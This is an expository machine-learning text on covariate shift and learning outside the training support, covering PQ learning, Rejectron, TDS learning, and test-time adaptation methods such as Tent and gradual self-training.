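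Two distributions can share a support and still have an unbounded density ratio. If training and test inputs both follow bell curves centred on zero, but the test curve is ten times as wide, a few extreme training examples receive enormous weights and dominate the result. Cortes and colleagues tested a similar case in two dimensions. When the training curves were 0.3 times as wide as the test curves, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. At 0.75 times the width, learning succeeded fairly quickly. Their guarantee for unbounded weights requires the average squared weight to be finite, which is true only when the training curves are more than about 0.71 times as wide as the test curves.

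In practice the learner must also estimate the weights, which requires unlabelled inputs from both distributions. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate the ratio of the test density to a mixture of the two densities, (1 − α) p_train + α p_test. This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so it is easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio. They prove that the method converges at near-optimal rates if, among other conditions, the unlabelled sample grows fast enough relative to the labelled one.

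### Outside the support, the weights have nothing to act on

At 45 grams, p_train is zero, so the density ratio is infinite. Capping the ratio doesn't help, because there is no 45-gram training example to apply it to.

The resulting error can be hard to notice. Suppose half the test objects weigh 45 grams, where a model's average loss is 30, and the other half fall within the training range, where its average loss is 2. The true test risk is 16, but the weighted training loss covers only the familiar half and comes to 0.5 × 2 = 1. A learner that estimates the weights well could detect the missing coverage, because they average ½ instead of 1, and could abstain on the unfamiliar half. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of modern problems with high-dimensional inputs.

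Unlabelled test inputs alone cannot determine the true function outside the training support, however cleverly a learner uses them. Suppose two functions, f and g, are equal on the training support but differ elsewhere. The labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs are the same whether the true function is f or g, so a learner makes the same predictions in both cases, however many test inputs it receives.

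If a 45-gram object slides 5 centimetres under f and 7 under g, any prediction is wrong by at least 1 centimetre for one of them. With two classes, suppose g reverses every label that f gives outside the support. Each prediction outside the support is then right under one function and wrong under the other, so the two error rates on those inputs sum to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. The same bounds hold on average for a learner that guesses at random.

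### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the task of learning from labelled examples of one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another, on which the learner will be tested. Ben-David and colleagues used the argument about f and g to find out which assumptions make the task possible. They started from a known bound, which holds for every rule h in a class:

test error of h ≤ training error of h + A + λ

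The term A measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that rules in the class can detect. λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves. If both are small, a rule that does well on the training data also does well on the test data. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether assuming covariate shift could replace either condition.

Covariate shift and a small A are not enough to guarantee a low test error. Suppose every training object weighs an odd number of milligrams and every test object an even number, with both sets spread evenly over the same range. Rules based on a cut-off mass can hardly separate the two sets, so A is close to zero. Every training object slides more than 10 centimetres. The test objects may all slide that far too, or none of them may. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no mass occurs in both sets.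 For any learner, and any number of labelled and unlabelled examples, the test error is at least ½ with probability at least ½ in one of the two cases. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if A is large.

Because we believe that sliding distance changes smoothly with mass, we rule out that it depends on whether the mass is an odd or even number of milligrams. A learner can't get that belief from unlabelled inputs, however many it has. It can use them to estimate A, but λ depends on the test labels, which it never sees.

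A learner may fail even when the training and test distributions share a support and have a small density ratio. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies learners that know a simple class containing a perfect rule for the test distribution. That rule may fit the rest of the training data badly, so the learner can't find it just by minimizing training error. According to Ben-David's 2012 summary, if the density ratio in this setting is at most 2 and N inputs are possible, learning can fail whenever the labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N). With ε = δ = 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples.

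The same work proves that, in some batch transduction settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, so the number of labels needed falls back to its usual level. However, the test distribution in these settings stays within the training support.

### When unlabelled inputs can help outside the support

The argument about f and g fails if the learner has reason to rule out g. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the training and test supports don't overlap, yet the best learner makes no errors. The training inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred on the origin. The test inputs lie on another vertical segment, one unit to the right and centred at an unknown height c. The learner knows in advance that the boundary between the classes is a straight line from the origin through the middle of the test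 segment. The unlabelled test inputs reveal c, and one labelled training example away from the origin shows which side of the line is positive, so together they determine every test label.

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to difficulty in such problems. In another of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle, and the learner knows that a line through the centre separates the classes. The training inputs cover a quarter of the circle. The best learner makes no errors on the opposite quarter, because opposite points always have opposite labels. Its average error is 12.5% on one of the adjacent quarters, which is closer to the training data. The learner needs no unlabelled inputs to predict labels on the opposite quarter, because it already knows the boundary's form.

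For the sliding objects, a batch of unlabelled 45-gram masses shows where the laboratory needs predictions. The batch would help determine the distances only if the laboratory also knew a link between the masses in a batch and how far they slide, comparable to the boundary running through the middle of the test segment.

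## What can be guaranteed when test inputs may lie anywhere?

A learner that cannot know the labels in some region can still avoid errors there by abstaining from prediction. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this to give a guarantee for batch transduction, where the learner receives labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from anywhere. The learner can keep its test error low while rarely abstaining on inputs like those in the training data.

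They assume two labels and a single rule f, from a class known in advance, that labels both training and test inputs. They assume nothing about where the test inputs lie, and an adversary may even choose them. In one of their examples, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. Each new scan may look normal alone, but a cluster of such scans in the test batch is suspicious.

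### An interval on the line

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with an interval. Suppose again that an object counts as "medium" if its mass lies between two unknown limits, and that the training objects weigh 20 to 40 grams. If the medium ones weigh 26 to 33 grams and the nearest objects on either side weigh 25 and 34, the limits must lie between 25 and 26 and between 33 and 34. A learner that abstains in those two gaps and predicts everywhere else makes no errors. It can even classify a 45-gram object as not medium, because a 34-gram object is too heavy. But if every training object above 26 grams is medium, the upper limit could be anywhere above 40, and the learner can rule out errors only by abstaining on every object heavier than 40 grams.

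The harder case is a training set with no medium objects. The medium range must then lie within one gap between neighbouring training masses, or beyond either end, but the learner can't tell which. Suppose it must decide where to abstain before it sees the test inputs. If it predicts "not medium" in some gap, all the test objects may lie in that gap and be medium, which gives an error of 100%. If it abstains in every gap, it abstains on almost every new object, including those from the training distribution.

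The learner can resolve this by using the test inputs. It abstains in any gap that contains more than k test objects and predicts "not medium" elsewhere. The medium range lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. With 10,000 training objects, 10,000 test objects and k = 100, it errs on at most 1% of the test objects. At most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 test objects each. Even if these are the widest gaps, they typically contain less than 6% of the training distribution, so the learner seldom abstains on familiar objects.

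Allowing the learner to abstain is just as necessary. Otherwise, nothing prevents it from mislabeling 45-gram objects whose label the training data do not determine. An adversary can also find a single input that a fixed classifier misclassifies and fill the test set with copies of it.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general task PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will predict. Two quantities measure its performance:

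abstention rate = probability that x ∉ S, for x drawn from P

error rate = probability that x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x drawn from Q

A PQ learner must keep the sum of the two at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in the class.

The definition limits abstention on P because no useful limit on Q is possible in general, since a learner should sometimes abstain on most of the test set. The abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If P and Q have no inputs in common, this distance is 1 and the limit allows any abstention rate on Q. Bounding the density ratio gives a more useful limit. If the density of Q is at most 4 times that of P everywhere, a learner that abstains on 1% of P abstains on at most 4% of Q.

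The error rate counts mistakes as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the learner abstains. With an error rate of 1%, a learner that predicts on only 2% of the test inputs could be wrong on half of its predictions.

### How Rejectron works

The algorithm, Rejectron, uses disagreement between rules to decide where to abstain:

1. Fit a rule h from the class to the training labels.
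2. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most remaining test inputs.
3. If c and h disagree on no more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain wherever c and h disagree, remove those test inputs, and return to step 2.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. For n training examples, the algorithm builds an artificial dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with its label under h, and each remaining test input once with the opposite of its label under h. Disagreeing with h on a single training example adds n + 1 errors, while disagreeing on all n test inputs removes only n, so the best-fitting rule is the required c.

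In the case with no medium training objects, h might classify everything as not medium. The first c then places the medium range in the gap with the most test objects, and Rejectron abstains there. The next c places it in the gap with the second most, and so on until no gap holds more than εn test objects.

The true rule f is always a candidate for c because it agrees with every training label. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The guarantee on errors therefore holds for any test set. Each round also removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

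Rejectron never abstains on a training example. Because so few rules define the region where it abstains, it is also unlikely to abstain on many new inputs from P. That probability depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

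For a class of VC dimension d, with n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, let

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

If Rejectron runs with ε = ε\*, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from Q is at most 2ε\* and its abstention rate on P is at most ε\*. For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are 26% and 13%, much looser than those from the gap argument above. With a million examples of each kind, they fall to about 3% and 1.5%.

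When training and test distributions match, the error of ordinary learning falls roughly in proportion to d/n. If test inputs may lie anywhere, the bound falls only as √(d/n), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many examples instead of 10 times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some function classes no learner can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

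Label noise further weakens what can be guaranteed. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates are both below 5%.

Abstention is unnecessary if test inputs must stay close to ordinary ones. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, consider an adversary who can move each test input only a limited distance from an ordinary one. Suppose that distance is 1 gram, and that some rule in the class labels every ordinary object correctly even when its mass changes by up to 2 grams. Their learner picks a rule that fits the training labels and that gives each test object the same label as everything within 1 gram of it. It predicts on every test object, and its error falls as d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. For intervals and 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is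 under half a percent. The guarantee covers a 41-gram object, which must have weighed 40 grams before the adversary changed it, but not a 45-gram one.

### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified method on eight handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case images only, and half of each test set was lower-case. The other half was upper-case in one test set, and in the other it was thousands of copies of a few images that the classifier got wrong, each copy with one pixel slightly altered. The method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the rest and seldom abstained on images from the training distribution.

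They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain. SelectiveNet did very well on the first test set, where it was supposed to abstain on upper-case letters and abstained on almost nothing else. Test inputs are therefore not always needed to recognize unfamiliar data. SelectiveNet failed on the repeated images, as any method must if it decides where to abstain without the test inputs.

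*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that the theory behind Rejectron assumes noiseless binary labels, zero training error and a perfect training procedure. Its method, Detectron, drops those assumptions but keeps the central idea of training classifiers to agree with an existing model on training data and disagree with it as much as possible on test data. It then uses the classifiers' disagreement with the model to test for a harmful shift.

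### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

A perfect training procedure is a strong requirement, because finding the best-fitting rule is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. In 2024 Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced a less demanding task, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. A TDS learner also receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, but it accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

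- If it accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- If the training and test distributions are identical, it accepts.

If 5% of the test objects weigh 45 grams, a PQ learner can abstain on those and predict for the rest, while a TDS learner may reject the entire batch.

A PQ learner becomes a TDS learner if it rejects the whole test set whenever it would abstain on too much of it. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved the surprising converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time and data.

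The proof turns a learner's decisions about whole batches into a test for single inputs. Suppose a TDS learner accepts 99% of batches of 100 inputs drawn from the training distribution, but only 49% of batches drawn from the test distribution. Replacing the inputs in a training batch with test inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by half a point or more. With the other 99 inputs held fixed, the learner's decision to accept or reject the batch is then a weak test of whether the remaining input came from the training or the test distribution.

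The algorithm uses many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again in each. It ends with three kinds of region. It uses the TDS learner's classifier where the learner accepts, and abstains where nearly all the probability comes from the test distribution. In the third kind, nearly all the probability comes from the training distribution, so the algorithm can make any prediction because few test inputs lie there.

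The equivalence also transfers hardness results. A halfspace is a rule with a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. With an arbitrary training distribution, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning the overlap of many halfspaces in the ordinary setting, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm even for the overlap of two. Klivans and colleagues show that PQ learning of halfspaces takes polynomial time if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. But these inputs may lie outside the training range. In the laboratory example, this would mean letting the laboratory push some 45-gram objects.

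Whether the equivalence holds for a fixed training distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions), remains open. The proof runs the TDS learner on separate regions of the training distribution, and a region of a Gaussian is not itself Gaussian, so a TDS learner designed for Gaussian inputs has no guarantee there. The proof does work for assumptions that still hold within each region, such as that all inputs lie within some bounds.

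### Faster algorithms for known training distributions

Fixed training distributions allow efficient algorithms. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in the number of input variables, D, for a fixed error ε. They cover halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees, with training inputs that are Gaussian or uniformly random bit strings, depending on the class. For halfspaces without label noise, the running time is D raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). Earlier PQ algorithms for this case took time exponential in a power of D.

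Their algorithm removes outliers from the test set. It searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the remaining test inputs than on the training inputs. For example, (mass − 30)² has a square more than five times as large for a 45-gram object as for any object between 20 and 40 grams. If the algorithm finds such a polynomial, it finds a threshold above which test inputs heavily outnumber training inputs, and abstains on those test inputs. Goel and colleagues also used the procedure to make TDS learning "tolerant", meaning that the learner must accept a test set if the total variation distance is small. Earlier TDS learners could reject one because of a tiny shift.

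The proof requires two polynomials that sandwich the target rule, one never above it and one never below it. The average squared gap between them must be small on the training distribution. The running time grows as D raised to the degree of the polynomials. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only the average gap to be small. This is easier to achieve, because a gap of 10 on one input in a thousand adds 0.1 to the average square but only 0.01 to the average. For several classes, polynomials of much lower degree are then enough.

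The method first learns a classifier from the training data. It then compares the averages of polynomials over training and test inputs, separately for the inputs this classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. These averages are called Chow parameters. The algorithm requires the averages of non-negative polynomials on the accepted test inputs to be at most about R times those on the training inputs, and it abstains on the inputs most responsible for any excess. Requiring the averages to match would be too strict. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, test inputs from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels everything above 0 positive. A learner that rarely abstains on training inputs must accept almost all the test inputs, so nearly 100% of those it accepts are positive, compared with 50% in training.

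Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare running times with the best earlier PQ results, for constant error and abstention rates:

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Earlier running time | Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" of s "and" conditions (DNF formulas) | Random bits | D^Õ(√s) | D^O(log² s) |
| Sign of a quadratic polynomial | Random bits | 2^O(D) | Polynomial in D |
| Sign of a polynomial of constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(D) | Polynomial in D |
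| Combinations of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | None known | Polynomial in D |

For DNF formulas, this nearly matches what is known for ordinary learning without a shift.

The factor R also determines how much errors grow. To abstain on at most a fraction η of the training distribution, the algorithm sets R to about 1/η. Training errors can then count up to 1/η times as much on the test set. If η is 10% and the best available rule is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, the guarantee allows errors on up to 21% of the test inputs, plus ε.

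A polynomial running time can also be impractical. For halfspaces with label noise, the 2024 running time is D to a power of order 1/ε⁴, so the exponent is about 10,000 for an error of 0.1. Some slowness is unavoidable for TDS learning too, at least for a broad family of algorithms. Stavropoulos (2026) proved in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that these algorithms need time of at least D to a power proportional to 1/ε for noisy halfspaces with Gaussian inputs.

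The same work tightens the error guarantee. The standard guarantee for noisy TDS learning allows up to three times the best rule's error even without shift. Stavropoulos instead requires that, for every rule in the class, the classifier's disagreement with that rule on the test inputs be at most the rule's training error plus ε. A learner can check this without test labels. The test error is then at most λ + ε. The learner cannot calculate λ, which is again the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves.

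Most of these efficient results apply only indirectly to out-of-support inputs, because no input is strictly out-of-support when the training inputs are Gaussian or uniformly random bits.

### Knowing where not to predict

PQ learning gives a learner a reliable way to recognize where it cannot extrapolate, but does not require it to make predictions outside the training support. If all the test objects weigh 45 grams, a learner that abstains on every one of them meets the guarantee.

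Rejectron predicts labels in new regions when the known class of rules determines them. In the first interval example, it classifies 45-gram objects as not medium, because no interval that fits the training labels contains them. But an inductive learner with the same class of rules would make the same prediction. The test inputs affect only where Rejectron abstains.

Simpler methods can fail to make even these predictions. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, which does not use the training labels. It abstains where two rules agree on the training inputs but differ on many test inputs. For example, one rule might label only objects between 44 and 46 grams medium, and another might label nothing medium. They agree on all training objects, so URejectron abstains on a large group of 45-gram objects even though the training labels determine how to classify them. The method in the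 letter experiments has the same weakness, since it abstains on whatever looks new.

The guarantee also applies to the batch as a whole, not to each input. If only one of 10,000 test objects weighs 45 grams, Rejectron may label it without any basis, because one error hardly changes the error rate. The theory covers two-way classification, so it doesn't directly apply to predicting how far a 45-gram object slides.

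Abstention can still prevent harm when one bad decision leads to another. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in one environment, but only the expert's situations in another. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. For example, a car that has learned only on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard. Some robot systems instead decide when to stop by scoring how well the training data cover the situation. If the expert never meets the same situations in the two environments, Goel, Pei and Wang's learner has to stop at the start.

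## Can a model be adapted to unlabelled test inputs from outside its training data?

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled test inputs to change a trained model's parameters or statistics. It is a practical form of batch transduction and involves no anchors. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine labels outside the training support, so each method has to assume some link between the inputs and the labels.

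Suppose the laboratory's model predicts how far an object slides from the reading on a scale. All the training readings were between 20 and 40 grams, but a new batch reads 45 to 65. Subtracting 25 from each reading corrects the predictions if a fault in the scale has added 25 grams, but makes them wrong if the objects really are heavier. Both cases produce the same readings, so the readings alone can't be used to distinguish them. In most successes of test-time adaptation, as with the faulty scale, familiar things look different and the method undoes the difference.

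### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which put each internal feature x on a standard scale and then adjust it:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned parameters. The simplest form of test-time adaptation recalculates μ and σ from the current test batch and changes nothing else.

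If the scale reading were such a feature, with training values spread evenly from 20 to 40, μ would be 30 and σ about 5.77. The fault moves μ to 55 and leaves σ unchanged. A reading of 60 then becomes (60 − 55)/5.77, or about 0.87, which is what a reading of 35 gave in training, so the model corrects the fault without anyone having identified it.

This works only if, without the fault, the batch would have had the same mean and spread as the training data. If the objects really weigh 45 to 65 grams, the model gives a 60-gram object the distance it should predict for a 35-gram one. The method can also do harm when the scale works. If a batch happens to contain only objects between 35 and 40 grams, re-estimation stretches this range over the whole training range, and the model treats a 35-gram object as if it weighed 20 grams.

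### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, combined re-estimated normalization with a second adjustment, which makes a classifier more confident. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

1. Recalculate μ and σ in every normalization layer and predict the class probabilities.
2. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c.
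3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy, and keep all other parameters fixed.
4. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose a model that distinguishes metal from wood gives three objects probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of being metal. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, a total of 1.85. Suppose a change in β then raises the log-odds of metal, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.5 for all three. The probabilities become 0.87, 0.71 and 0.52, and the total entropy falls to 1.68. The model's prediction for the third object has changed from wood to metal, and the total entropy is lower whether or not the new prediction is correct.

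Tent therefore assumes that confident predictions tend to be right. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, relate entropy minimization to the assumption, also used in transductive support vector machines, that boundaries between classes pass through regions with few inputs. They add that entropy minimization needs a good starting point. It would probably not help a randomly initialized model, but a trained model's boundary already fits similar data fairly well.

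Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain copies of standard test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, the error rates were as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| Re-estimated normalization only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Training on confident predictions | 15.7% | 41.2% |
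| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimated normalization alone accounts for 23.5 of Tent's 26.5 points of improvement. We'd expect this if most of the gain comes from undoing a corruption, because the corrupted images show the same objects in the same proportions and differ only in how they look. On the larger ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with re-estimated normalization, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%.

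Tent had mixed results when the test images came from a different source. For a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, one pass of Tent lowered the error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. But for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, Tent raised the error on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. Making predictions more confident doesn't help when most of them are wrong. A method that trained on both collections together, using labels only for the handwritten digits, reduced the error on house numbers to 38.7%, so the unlabelled house numbers contained useful information that Tent could not extract.

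### Training on an auxiliary task

In test-time training, the model is trained on an auxiliary task using the test input before it predicts that input's label. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the task of predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which needs no human labels.

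Their network has early layers shared by both tasks and a separate branch for each. During training, it learns to recognize objects and predict rotations at the same time. When a test image arrives, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, updating the shared layers. The object branch, which stays fixed, then classifies the image using the updated features.

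The standard version discards these updates before the next image, so no test image affects the prediction for another. In that respect it is still inductive, although its prediction rule is unusually elaborate. The online version keeps the updates and is a form of batch transduction. Both versions require a specially prepared model, whereas Tent works on an existing one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a choice between depending on a relevant auxiliary task and on signals that may be unreliable.

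For test-time training to work, an adjustment that improves rotation prediction must also improve object recognition. Sun and colleagues proved that, for smooth, convex losses, a small enough step that lowers the auxiliary (rotation) loss also lowers the main (recognition) loss if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions, meaning that their inner product exceeds some positive number. Neural networks are not convex, but the pattern held in the team's experiments with them. Across 75 test sets of corrupted images, the correlation between this inner product and the improvement from test-time training was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

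The method doesn't help when the auxiliary task gives no useful signal. On video frames, a network that had learned both tasks but stayed fixed at test time had 15.5% accuracy for dogs, and the method raised this to 21.6%. For aeroplanes, accuracy stayed at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane images had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an aeroplane in the sky can look plausible at any angle.

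The gains were also smaller on images without artificial corruption. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, adaptation reduced the error from 16.7% to 15.9%. The fixed network's error on the original test set was 8.1%, so adaptation reversed less than a tenth of the increase in error. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the online version more than tripled accuracy for many types of corruption.

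Sun and colleagues also tried noise that grew steadily stronger during the test. Errors still rose, but more slowly with online updates than without them. When the change is gradual, the learner can adapt while its predictions are still mostly correct.

### Carrying labels along a chain of small shifts

In self-training, a model labels new inputs with its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, and then trains on them. The method assumes that most pseudo-labels are correct, but this assumption fails when the new inputs differ greatly from the training data.

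Suppose wooden objects read 20 to 28 grams on the scale and metal ones 32 to 40, so the model puts the boundary at 30. The scale then drifts upwards by 1.5 grams a week. After eight weeks, wood reads 32 to 40 and metal 44 to 52. The original model now classifies everything as metal, so it would learn nothing from training on its own labels at this point.

Self-training can follow the drift if it gets a new unlabelled batch each week. After one week, wood reads 21.5 to 29.5 and metal 33.5 to 41.5. The old boundary still separates them, and a classifier that maximises the margin moves it to 31.5. Repeating this every week puts the boundary at 42 after eight weeks, which is correct. The metal readings are now outside the original range. The label of a 35-gram reading has also changed from metal to wood, so self-training has handled more than covariate shift.

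Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this idea on three datasets. The first was artificial 100-dimensional data in which two bell-shaped classes gradually moved and changed shape. The second was a set of handwritten digits, with labelled images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, target images by 55 to 60, and unlabelled images by the angles between. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the model couldn't follow an individual image. The third was a set of American high-school portraits, which the model had to classify by gender. The labelled set was 2,000 portraits from 1905 to 1935, followed by 14,000 unlabelled portraits and a target set of 2,000 from 1969 to 1973.

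They compared gradual self-training with the original classifier and two other forms of self-training, one using only the target data and one using all the unlabelled data at once. The average accuracies over five runs were as follows:

| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target data | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
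| Self-training on all data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Most of the gain on the rotated digits came from the order of the data, since training on the same images all at once raised accuracy by only six points. This result is among the best evidence that unlabelled inputs can adapt a classifier to a region where direct transfer fails. The portraits are a more realistic test, and the gain was smaller. The original classifier was 98% accurate on portraits from its own period, so gradual self-training recovered somewhat more than a third of the lost accuracy.

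#### How errors build up

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound for linear classifiers that must keep a margin γ between the boundary and the data. Let ρ be the farthest that any input has to move when one batch's distribution turns into the next, with each class moving separately. If ρ is less than γ and the class proportions stay the same, then with high probability

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) × old loss + L + s

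L is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier achieves on the new data. The loss also counts inputs that are on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin. The sampling term s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs.

In the drifting-scale example, γ is 2 grams and ρ is 1.5, so the first factor is 8. It falls to about 2.7 if ρ is 0.5. The factor is never below 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five shifts, each a quarter of the margin, and unlimited unlabelled data, an initial loss of 0.1% gives a bound of about 36%. If the classes are perfectly separable and the initial loss is zero, the loss stays at zero.

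Kumar and colleagues constructed shifts under which the loss can double every two steps until it reaches 50%, so the exponential growth is not just a weakness of the proof. Stronger assumptions avoid this growth. If each class follows a bell curve with equal spread in every direction, the class centres move slowly enough and unlabelled data are unlimited, a closely related procedure that starts near the best classifier finds the best one at every step.

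Self-training also needs regularization and definite labels to change the model usefully. Regularization limits how large the model's weights can grow. Because a classifier's pseudo-labels match its own predictions, training without regularization can make it more confident without moving its boundary. The labels must be definite, such as "metal", because a model trained to reproduce its own probabilities has no error to correct. In a separate test on rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with probabilities as labels. Regularization was still needed with more data, whereas in supervised learning more data often makes it unnecessary.

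The inputs themselves must also change gradually along the chain, not just the proportions in which they are mixed. Kumar and colleagues built a second chain of 20 batches in which the share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees rose by 5 percentage points at a time, while the rest stayed almost upright. Neighbouring batches had similar distributions, but each newly rotated digit turned by about 55 degrees in a single step. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for direct self-training.

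#### When no chain exists

Later work tries to limit the build-up of errors or construct missing steps. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes a weighting scheme to stabilize the transitions. In *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) generate artificial intermediate data because real intermediate data are often unavailable or don't help. According to *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026), one way to create such data is to move the training distribution into the test distribution along a path that keeps total movement small.

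Generated steps require an assumption that real ones do not. After eight weeks of drift, the scale's readings form two clusters, at 32–40 and 44–52 grams. Both classes may have moved up by 12 grams, or metal may have stayed at 32–40 while the wooden objects now come from a heavier batch that reads 44–52. Real readings from the weeks between would show which happened, but generating the steps requires assuming one or the other.

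*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.0% on rotated digits, 87.6% on the portraits and 76.1% on Cover Type, a tabular dataset about forests. In its tests on rotated digits, removing the intermediate data reduced accuracy the most. Even recent methods therefore depend heavily on having some intermediate data.

### When adaptation makes predictions worse

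By 2023, researchers knew that test-time adaptation was fragile. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods on a common benchmark. Results depended strongly on each method's settings and on the original model, and no method handled every common type of shift.

Choosing settings is a particular problem because the user has no test labels to guide the choice. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) chose settings without the full test labels. Only one method was robust to how the settings were chosen, and it reset the model to its initial state at every step. The selection strategies that gave consistently good results used either a few labelled test inputs or some of the original training data.

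#### Small and correlated batches

A small batch gives poor estimates of μ and σ, so Sun and colleagues, whose batches each contained copies of a single image, avoided batch normalization. Even a large batch can be uninformative if its inputs resemble one another, as successive video frames do. If nearly all the inputs look like metal, Tent can lower entropy by making the model classify everything as metal. Researchers say a model has collapsed when it predicts only one class, or a few, across all inputs.

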